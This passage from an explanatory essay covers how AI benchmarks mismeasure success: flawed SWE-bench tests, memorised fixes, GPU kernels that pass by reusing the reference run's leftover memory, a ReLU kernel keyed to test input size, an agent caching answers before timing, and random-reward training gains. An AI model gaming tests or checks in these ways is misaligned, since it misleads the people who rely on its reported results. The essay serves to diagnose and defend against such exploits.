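Repetition and process scores both start from the benchmark's pass or fail result for each patch. Two audits in early 2026 found that this result is often wrong, with some incorrect patches passing and some correct ones failing.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

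- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct patches over details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others that the developers fixed at the same time.
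- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, though those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of it.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. When OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

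The tests also let wrong patches through. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write additional tests, first for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It then had the model write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to reject any that still passed. These patches served as negative controls. The positive controls were patches that worked the same way as the developers' fix, and the software loosened any new test that rejected one.

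The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put the agent in fifth place. In one task, a password has to be converted to text before another program can use it. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without doing the conversion.

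Strict new tests can have the same fault that OpenAI found. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that added tests may reject valid alternatives as well as expose errors. They cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' version, some by changing a different part of the code. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand and found 53 tasks where the new tests required details of the developers' patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

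A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Scores fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has since audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. Leading models went from passing 23.3% of its public tasks to 80.3% in eight months.

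### How the faults affect both methods

Narrow tests can make a capable agent look erratic. Suppose an agent always fixes the bug but chooses the function name that the tests expect only one time in five. Its pass@5 is 67% and its pass^5 is 0.03%, even though its ability to fix the bug never varies. Weak tests can make an agent look more capable than it is. If the tests don't check the password conversion, an agent that always omits it gets a perfect pass^*k* on that task, and so does one that remembers the developers' fix.

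AgentLens builds its reference graphs from passing runs, so a wrong patch that passes can become part of the standard for judging other runs. Removing the runs it classed as Lucky from the graphs made little difference to the results, but a wrong patch can just as easily come from a run that scored highly.

A process score also can't reveal whether an agent remembered the fix. Opus 4.5 had the lowest share of lucky passes, at 0.5%. But one of the AgentLens tasks is an Astropy problem for which OpenAI got Opus 4.5 to recite the exact lines that the developers had removed. An agent that already knows those lines can open the right file, make the edit and run the tests, and its steps will look exemplary. This doesn't show that Opus 4.5 relied on memory in the AgentLens runs, but its low share of lucky passes can't rule it out.

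The data for testing AgentLens directly already exist. The 2,614 runs include about five attempts per model at each task, and Yu and colleagues have published stronger tests for all 500 tasks. One could compare lucky and solid passes on the same task, which matters because ten tasks supply 63% of the lucky ones. If the label is right, a model with a lucky pass should fail more of its other attempts at that task than a model with a solid pass, and its patch should fail the stronger tests more often. The difference should be largest for the supposed incomplete fixes and small for the divergent ones. Someone would still have to check the rejected patches against the task descriptions, because an overly strict test can reject a valid solution, especially an unusual one.

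## GPU kernels: when the reference run leaves the answer behind

The tests in SWE-bench Verified exist before the agent starts work, but benchmarks for GPU code usually compute the correct answer during the evaluation by running a trusted routine as a control alongside the agent's. A flaw discovered in early 2025 meant that the agent's routine could get the correct answer from one such control.

A GPU is a processor that does thousands of calculations at once, and a *kernel* is a small program that runs on it, for example to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers). AI models run on GPUs, so faster kernels save money. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, roughly estimates the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more.

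KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford researchers, gives the agent a reference routine written in PyTorch, a programming library, and asks for a faster version. The evaluator runs both on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance. It then calculates the speedup by dividing the reference routine's running time by that of the agent's version.

The fastest possible kernel is one that does nothing. Only the check on its output prevents it from getting the best score.

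### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for GPUs, then improve the fastest ones over several rounds. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) claimed speedups of up to 381x for an operation called instance normalisation and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was only 1.34x.

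Outside programmers soon found that the extreme results did not hold up. When they timed the matrix kernel actually doing the multiplication, it took about three times as long as PyTorch.

Sakana admitted the fault and apologised within days. It said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases" (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The revised version of *The AI CUDA Engineer* says "a small percentage of cases" instead. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, made a preliminary estimate that the true gain would be 10% to 100%, according to *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

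The revised paper reports speedups of about 4.1x for instance normalisation and about 4.4x for the triangular multiplication. The PyTorch reference multiplies the full matrices, zeros included, and a kernel that skips the zeros needs only about a sixth of the multiplications, which can explain the 4.4x speedup, but no similar saving could explain 147x.

Six days before the announcement, METR had already reported removing a result that was "way too fast", and suspected that the kernel had received the memory used by the reference solution. According to Halfacree's original article, written before the correction, Sakana had also thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. So the company had seen this problem, or a very similar one, and apparently removed the bad results without preventing every way of producing them.

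### How a kernel that does nothing can pass

The fault was in the measurement, and it takes four steps:

1. The evaluator runs the reference routine, which writes its answer into the GPU's memory.
2. PyTorch frees memory that the routine no longer needs, but doesn't erase it. A copy of the answer can remain there.
3. The agent's kernel asks for memory to hold its own output, and may receive the block with the old answer in it.
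4. The kernel writes nothing. The evaluator reads the block, finds a perfect match and records a very short running time.

This can happen by accident. A bug can make a kernel stop early, and a search for the fastest kernel will then select it. Sakana's system sampled 40 kernels for each task, or 10,000 in all. If one in 500 did nothing and inherited the right answer, there would be only 20 such kernels, but each would probably be the fastest for its task, and the headline figures would come from them.

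The test is whether the kernel's output matches the reference. Working kernels nearly always match. A kernel that does nothing should almost never match, but it matches nearly 100% of the time when it receives the answer left over from the reference run. A match then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it gives almost no evidence that the kernel works. Ranking by speed makes this worse because it puts the kernel that does nothing above every working kernel.

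### Running the routines in the opposite order

The programmer @main_horse, whom Sakana credits with helping to find the fault, ran the reference and the kernel in both orders. The kernel passed when it ran second but failed when it ran first, because the reference had not yet left an answer in memory for it to reuse.

| Order | Kernel that does the work | Kernel that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
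| Reference, then kernel | Passes | Can pass |
| Kernel, then reference | Passes | Fails |

In a sound test, the order of the runs makes no difference, because each routine's output depends only on its inputs. If the verdict changes with the order, something has passed from one run to the other. The swap is more useful than most controls because the experimenter doesn't need to know what was passed, or even suspect memory, whereas catching the date-sorter in the file task required someone to think of the dates.

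Order mattered in Pfungst's number-card series for a similar reason. If the blind trial with each card had come second, Hans might have remembered the answer from the first trial.

Swapping the order can also expose faults in the timing. The routine that runs first may be slowed by start-up work that the second avoids, or the second may run faster because its inputs are already in the processor's fast memory. If the reference runs second, a kernel can change its result by overwriting the inputs or changing a global setting, such as the precision of the arithmetic. In some KernelBench tasks, the right answer itself depended on how many calls had come before, because the neural networks kept internal state between calls. Comparing the outputs and times of both routines in both orders is therefore worthwhile.

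If the evaluator repeats the comparison on the same inputs, the reference's answer from the first round may still be in memory when the kernel runs in the second, even if the kernel runs first in each round. To prevent this, the evaluator can either use new inputs for each round or fill the output memory with recognisably wrong numbers before the kernel starts. Swapping the order of the runs also can't detect a shortcut that doesn't depend on an earlier run.

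Some developers have made the swap permanent. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write kernels by rewarding correct and fast ones. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) report in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that the model's kernels sometimes reused the reference's output during training, and that the team changed its evaluator to run the kernel before the reference. This prevents the reuse, but an evaluator that always uses one order can't reveal an order effect, so an occasional run in the other order is still a useful health check.

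### Repairs to the tasks

Later in 2025 the maintainers of KernelBench released a repaired version, described in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. They list kernels that do nothing and reuse memory among the common faults, along with kernels that do their work where the timer doesn't record it. Their repairs were mostly to the tasks:

- They made many tasks larger. A simple operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, had taken 0.013 milliseconds, so short a time that the fixed cost of starting a kernel could swamp any difference in quality. It now takes 6.97 milliseconds.
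- They passed the networks' internal state in and out explicitly, so that nothing carries over between calls.
- They rearranged or replaced tasks whose answer hardly depended on the input.
- They added a tool for drawing inputs from several random distributions, although the tasks don't use it by default.

They also suggest comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 990 trillion of these a second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, and any faster time must be wrong. This check needs no reference run, but it catches only impossible results. A kernel can skip half the work and still stay within the limit. The maintainers advise reading the code of any kernel with a high score.

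In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana (2025) introduced robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests each kernel with several sets of inputs and starting values. They also reran an improved version of their system on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

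That fall does not measure the effect of leftover memory. Most of the 88 tasks on the researchers' exclusion lists are there only because a language model judged the reference routine inefficient. In one, the reference multiplies by a diagonal matrix as if its zeros were ordinary numbers. A kernel's 51x speedup on that task was real, but a programmer could have got much of it by rewriting the PyTorch code. In another, the last steps turn every input into the same constant, so a kernel that wrote out the constant gave the correct answer and scored 123.6x.

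How many of these tasks to exclude is a matter of judgement. METR removed 45 of 250, while KernelBench's maintainers kept some unusual or redundant operations because real programs contain them. Noticing wasted work is a useful skill, but it is different from writing fast GPU code.

On robust-kbench's own tasks, the system's speedups reached 2.5x, which is far smaller and much easier to believe than the gains Sakana first announced. Kernels for two simpler operations lost speed on input sizes they had not been tuned for, while a kernel for a more complex operation kept its advantage.

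### Audits in 2026

A slow reference can also inflate an agent's measured speedup. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode called TF32 that multiplies matrices faster but slightly less precisely, and it takes one line of code to turn on. KernelBench's reference left it off, while the agents' kernels could use it. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned it on for the reference and added hidden inputs that were three times larger, a hundred times smaller, or negative. The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. On tasks that combine several operations, turning on TF32 for the reference lowered its speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only to 0.85x.

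The hidden inputs exposed a kernel that changing the run order would not have caught. For ReLU, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the size of the test input and returned the input unchanged. The standard test inputs were never negative, so the output was always right, and the kernel scored 374x.

GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half the tasks, so its average of 0.88x doesn't mean it can't write fast kernels. That average also can't be compared directly with METR's average of 1.81x for OpenAI's o3-mini a year earlier. METR counted a task as 1x whenever the agent failed to beat the reference, so no agent could average below 1x.

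Zhang and colleagues dropped three tasks because the correct answer is zero whatever the input. One of them applies a three-dimensional convolution, normalises the result and averages it. The revised AI CUDA Engineer paper still shows a speedup of 128.5x on that task. Fixing the memory fault could not have removed this result, because a kernel can write zeros without reusing the answer the reference run left in memory.

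Martínez and Sorensen found that the KernelBench evaluator can pass wrong kernels and reject correct ones. One task, softmax, turns each row of numbers into fractions that add up to 1. The test rows have 393,216 entries, so the correct fractions are a few millionths, but the evaluator accepts errors of up to one ten-thousandth. A kernel that skipped half its output positions passed, and by this arithmetic one that returned all zeros should pass too. The evaluator also rejected a textbook matrix multiplication because its rounding errors differed from the reference's.

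They conclude that testing can't be made adequate and that agents should supply formal proofs that their kernels are correct. They had language-model agents write kernels with such proofs for all 100 of the simplest KernelBench tasks. The proofs are a strong answer to the softmax problem, although some set no limit on rounding error. They also don't show that the timer measured the kernel's work.

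It takes less work to test the evaluator with kernels whose quality is already known. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a system that runs correct, broken and deliberately deceptive kernels through its checks and reports how often each check rejects a good kernel or accepts a bad one. These kernels serve as positive and negative controls for the evaluator. The simplest negative control, a kernel that writes nothing, could have exposed the fault in Sakana's evaluator before the search began.

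*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 of its agents' submissions, 14.5% of the total, for faults like these. The most common fault was doing the arithmetic at lower precision than the task required. In 67 cases, the kernel saved correct results during the correctness check and returned them again during timing. The true share could be higher or lower because the automatic checks can miss faults or raise false alarms.

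### Work done before the timer starts

Leftover state can also include answers that the kernel itself saved during an earlier, untimed run. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, an account by the AI agent Twinkle published on its user's website in July 2026, describes a clear case. Twinkle was competing on a public leaderboard for a matrix calculation called eigendecomposition. Its best legitimate program took 29.9 milliseconds on average. Another version took 1.2 milliseconds and immediately ranked first.

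Before starting the timer, the evaluator ran each program once on the test matrices to check its answers. It then timed the program on matrices with the same contents. The faster version saved its answers from the first run and looked them up in the timed run. It had calculated every answer correctly, but before the timer started.

Timing a program's first call on a matrix against its later calls would reveal this, as would timing a fresh process against one that has already run on the same inputs. Swapping the program with a reference would not reveal it, because the program relied on nothing from any other routine. A program that does the computation on every call should take about as long each time, apart from start-up time. This one would have been slow at first and then about 25 times faster.

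Twinkle proposes giving each timed call an input the program has never seen. Keeping the inputs secret isn't enough if the evaluator times the same one repeatedly, because the program could save its answer from the first timed call and reuse it for the rest. Twinkle also points out that saving answers is legitimate in a service that gets the same request many times. A benchmark that wants to allow it could publish separate times for new and repeated inputs.

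Other benchmarks have similar rules. *CANN Bench* (2026) gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can validate the output and attribute the measured time to the kernel's own work. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs kernels inside a complete AI system and measures the system's response time and accuracy using separate processes that the kernel can't alter. Moving work outside the kernel's timing still delays the response, and returning an old result soon makes the system's answers wrong.

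## Mathematics training: when random rewards worked almost as well as correct ones

In the GPU benchmarks, a kernel could pass because the answer was still in the computer's memory. A language model can also answer test questions by recalling answers from its earlier training, as some coding models did with SWE-bench fixes. Such recall is one suspected cause of a strange result from 2025, when random rewards improved a model's mathematics score almost as much as correct ones.

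### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) applies this to problems whose answers a simple program can check. One round has three steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
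3. The training algorithm makes the words of the better solutions more probable and the words of the worse ones less probable.

A popular algorithm for the third step, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each solution with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight get the same reward, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

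The usual observable is the gain, which is the model's accuracy on a mathematics test after training minus its accuracy before. To conclude that the model learned mathematics from the rewards, researchers need to know how large the gain is when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. The negative control is therefore a training run in which a coin toss decides each reward. It is also a sham control, because the problems, the algorithm and the length of training stay the same.

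### The random-reward result

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
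| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

The coin toss produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. Changing the probability of a reward to 70%, 30% or 0.1% eventually gave similar gains, while a probability of zero changed nothing, as the formula implies. Wu, Zhang and colleagues later repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and also found a clear gain from random rewards.

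When rewards are random, unrewarded solutions are just as likely to be right as rewarded ones. GRPO reinforces the rewarded solutions and pushes down the others, so the two effects on right solutions should cancel. Random rewards therefore don't seem to work just because most of the rewarded solutions are right.

By contrast, Meta's Llama models and OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Correct rewards still improved OLMo2, so a gain on that model is good evidence that the content of the rewards mattered.

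### What this does to other papers

Suppose a paper introduces a new kind of reward and reports that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 18 points. Rewards assigned by coin toss produced a larger gain. A useless method would therefore give such a result about as often as a good one, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the result is little evidence that the new reward works.

Shao and colleagues list ten recent papers that were exposed to this problem because they drew their conclusions mainly from this model. They tried two of the published methods on ten models: rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and training it on a single problem. Both methods worked well on the Qwen models but often produced no gain on others. Training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, only 4.6 points more than coin-toss rewards did.

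Researchers can't just subtract 21.4 points from their own results, because the gain from random rewards depends on the details of training. The coin-toss run had gained 15.6 points after 150 steps and reached 21.4 only after 300. An earlier draft of *Spurious Rewards*, described in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, reported gains of 15.8 points with random rewards and 24.6 with correct ones. Each experiment therefore needs its own random-reward run with the same problems, prompt and number of steps. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as diagnostic controls, along with tests on several model families.

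### Memorised problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that the test problems had appeared in the huge amounts of internet text used in Qwen's original training. To check, they gave models the beginning of each problem and let them continue. Given only the opening words of one problem, "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the problem exactly and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different problem.

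The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60% | 3.80% |
| AMC, a US school competition | 42.17% | 0% |
| AIME 2024, a harder one | 20.00% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.37% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

This is a good way to detect memorised text. Llama's 3.80% shows roughly how often a model can guess the rest of a MATH-500 problem, and Qwen's result is 14 times as high. Qwen failed on the newest tests, so it isn't just unusually good at guessing. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the unfinished MATH-500 problems correctly, against 2.0% on LiveMathBench.

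Qwen remembers problems, but that doesn't show that random rewards work by bringing those memories out. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, with up to 20 operations on whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems that mostly disappeared on ten-step problems.

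They conclude that memorised test problems caused the gain on MATH-500. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because the clean experiment also used different training problems and a different kind of mathematics. The answer to one of its problems was 8586.00036544592, and an exact match is so unlikely that the correct-reward run gave partial credit for near misses. A habit that helps with competition problems might be useless for long calculations, whether or not the model has seen the problems before.

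The two AIME tests are a closer comparison because they come from the same competition, a year apart. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 test, part of which it had memorised. On the 2025 test, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. We would expect this difference if the gains came from memorisation, but each test has only 30 problems, so the gap of about six points is about two problems.

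The MinervaMath results are harder to explain by memorization. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that MinervaMath and MATH-500 showed the largest changes after training with spurious rewards. Yet Qwen could complete only one of MinervaMath's 272 problems when given the first 60% of each. Either the model remembers the answers but not the wording, or something other than memory raised its score.

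Memorisation also needn't involve exact copies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar problems when someone changes the numbers, which it couldn't do by repeating stored answers. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, suggested in Interconnects that Qwen had trained on near-copies of test problems with different numbers. He cautioned that outsiders can't confirm this without the training data.

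### An unfamiliar prompt

Qwen solved only 49.4% of the problems at the start, despite apparently having memorised many of them, and the prompt format seems to be part of the reason. Developers usually wrap each question in a *chat template*, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, so its developers had not yet trained it on conversations. Wu and colleagues found that the template sharply lowered its score, and that training with rewards mostly brought the score back to its level without the template. On this account, the model learns to handle the format during training and can then use what it already remembers.

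The conversational version of the same model, which its developers had trained with the template, gained very little in the same experiment. This difference is hard to explain by memorisation alone, since the two versions presumably saw much of the same text.

Even nonsense can change the starting score. Shao and colleagues found that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt sometimes improved it considerably.

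Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reached a similar view after examining seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below those in the model's official release or in standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. Official scores can come from prompts that include worked examples, so the comparison isn't always like for like. But a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which takes almost no effort.

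### Looking inside the model

Yan and colleagues looked for the memory mechanism inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured *perplexity*, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. As training with wrong rewards went on, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while the perplexity of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The Qwen pattern fits a model that is getting better at producing particular answers while getting worse at modelling the problems.

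They then traced the effect to a few of the model's layers, the successive stages that process a text. They restored layers 18 to 20 to their original settings and left the rest of the trained model alone. Accuracy on a set of supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on a set from LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. So these layers matter more for the MATH-500 problems than for the newer LiveMathBench ones.

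It is less clear whether the problems they called leaked depended on memory. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a better format would produce the same change. The untrained model scored 78% on the leaked problems in this experiment, so it could already solve most of them under some conditions.

The final test weakened the suspected memory circuit whenever a detector flagged a problem as probably leaked. The model then failed 19 of the 128 MATH-500 problems it had newly learned to solve. This shows dependence on the circuit for only 15% of those problems, but the intervention was partial, so the other 109 successes may also have involved memory. Accuracy on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench didn't change, because the detector never flagged a problem in either benchmark and so the circuit was never weakened.

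### Clipping and old habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, a feature of the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO reuses each batch of solutions for several small updates, and clipping limits how far these can move the model. If the limit is 20%, for example, good rewards stop pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by more than 20%, and bad rewards stop pushing it down once it has fallen by more than 20%.

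With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out on average while the probability stays within the limits. Outside the limits, only the pushes back towards its starting value remain.

Tokens that are already very probable can get the extra upward push but not the downward one. A token that starts at 85% would have to reach 102% to pass the upper limit and be pushed down, which is impossible, but it is still pushed up if it falls below 68%. A token that starts at 50% can pass either limit, at 40% or 60%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen habits that are already strong.

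One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code that it has no way to run. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up the output "10.816653826391969", which is right to 14 decimal places, and then gave the exact answer, 3√13. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 solutions contained code. Of those, 60.9% were correct, compared with about 28% of the solutions without code. (A table in the paper gives 35% for the solutions without code, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions containing code to 95.6%.

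If accuracy had stayed the same both with and without code, this shift would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly by making the untrained model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points. The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because writing code doesn't help that model.

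The habit of writing code doesn't explain all the results. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only in solutions without Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers under the same condition still improved scores on MATH-500. The researchers suggest that training also encourages other useful habits in the model, such as repeating itself less.

The evidence on clipping is mixed. When Shao and colleagues turned it off in three different ways, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps. But further runs without clipping were erratic, and some reached high scores by chance. In the 2025 version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism for future work, while in the revised 2026 abstract they present clipping as the explanation.

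The clipping and memorisation explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Wu and colleagues also argue that clipping strengthens an existing habit, but in their account the habit is recalling answers rather than writing code. They found that the correct tokens were typically very probable on MATH-500 but had a probability of around 50% on the ten-step arithmetic problems, where clipping does not favour them.

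### Gains in stronger models

Chen, Li and colleagues rejected both accounts as complete explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025). They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful. Clipping makes the model's output more predictable, but they found that this alone doesn't improve its score. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen.

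They argue that a strong model is more likely to improve under random rewards because it writes fewer wrong solutions, so the rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and do less damage.

Gains outside Qwen would seriously challenge an explanation based only on Qwen's memory. But QwQ comes from the same developers as Qwen, and some of the other models were distilled, meaning trained on another model's output. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on MATH-500, the test under suspicion. They also cite contrary findings from Oertell and colleagues, whose random-reward training did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

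Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards can work on unfamiliar problems. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved versions of OLMo2, one from the end of general training and one from early in a later stage with more task-focused data. They trained both versions on the same sets of solutions with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set.

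| Who wrote the solutions | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version | Best final score, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version began at 13.5%, so its best run, at 80.0%, gained 66.5 points. That one run accounts for nearly all of the average gain in its row, and the other fifteen gained an average of about 0.4 points. The later version's gains from its own solutions are more convincing, because the fifteen runs other than the best one still gained an average of nearly 12 points.

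Within each row, the two versions received the same number of accidentally rewarded mistakes, so Chen and colleagues' argument about damage can't explain why the later version gained more. The difference came from something about the model itself. Word-for-word memorisation can't explain the larger gain either, although the task-focused data may have included many similar problems.

Mao and colleagues also trained a slightly later version of OLMo2 on prompts in which random tokens replaced the problem. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. So a model can sometimes improve without correct rewards or even real problems, provided something in the prompt triggers the right kind of behaviour.

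### What is still in dispute

*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, calls the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Under every proposed explanation, though, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can gain about 20 points on MATH-500 from rewards that carry no information about which answers are right, so such a gain doesn't show that the model learned mathematics from the reward.

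Correct rewards may still teach the model something, since only they produced steady gains on Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems. Correct and random rewards also changed the model's solutions in different ways, and this difference is more informative here than the gains. After 150 steps, the model trained with random rewards used code on 410 of the 500 test problems, while the one trained with correct rewards used it on only 237 and had become much better at solving problems in ordinary language.

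### An experiment that could separate the causes

Wu and colleagues compared old competition problems with new arithmetic. A better experiment would compare problems that differ only in whether the model has seen them. Researchers could write several hundred new problems in the style of MATH-500 and split them randomly into two halves. They would then train Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, in the ordinary way, on text that includes one half with its solutions. Before going on, they should check that the model can complete problems from the half it trained on but not from the other half.

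Next they would train the model with random rewards on other problems, with clipping on in some runs and off in others. The starting score should come from the best available prompt, so that learning the format can't count as a gain. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Main cause of the gain | Leaked half | Unseen half | Effect of turning clipping off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised problems | Large gain | Little gain | Depends on how the model retrieves the answers |
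| Prompt format | Little gain | Little gain | Little, since there is no gain to lose |
| Clipping that strengthens general habits | Large gain | Large gain | Average gain disappears |
| Model strength | Large gain | Large gain | Gain remains |

To test the role of model strength, the researchers could repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger models. They should do many runs with each and report them all, because a single run can account for most of an average gain, as it did for Mao and colleagues. The causes may also work together. If clipping brings out memorised answers, as Wu and colleagues believe, there should be a large gain only on the leaked half with clipping turned on.

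## Adding or withholding the answer to find out where a success came from

Researchers rarely know exactly what a language model memorised in its original training, but they can control what an agent sees during a test. If they suspect a success depended on some piece of information, they can supply it and see whether the score rises, or remove it and see whether the score falls. In the file task, an experimenter might leave a note that names the right folder, or reset the folder dates.

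These experiments are especially useful for agents that search the web, because the answers to many benchmarks are online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on six public benchmarks and found that retrieving benchmark material could inflate performance by up to 4%.

An agent that reads a leaked answer may not have needed it. In a revision to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a small test of this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Improved checks flagged 11 cases in which a team of agents had solved a problem in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the team still solved 8 of the 11. Its overall score fell by 0.24 percentage points, whereas marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. The 8 successes only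 roughly indicate what the team could do unaided, because results vary by chance between runs and the team may have found other copies of the answers.

### Planting a right answer and a wrong one

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, planted answers deliberately. Their benchmark, AcquaBench, uses questions from HotpotQA, which require a reader to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model answered every question in three conditions:

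- In *CLEAN*, the model could read only the passages that the benchmark supplies.
- In *GOLD*, one of those passages had an extra sentence stating the correct answer.
- In *SHAM*, the same passage had the same extra sentence with a wrong answer in it. Luo and Peng took the wrong answer from another question and matched it for broad type and approximate length.

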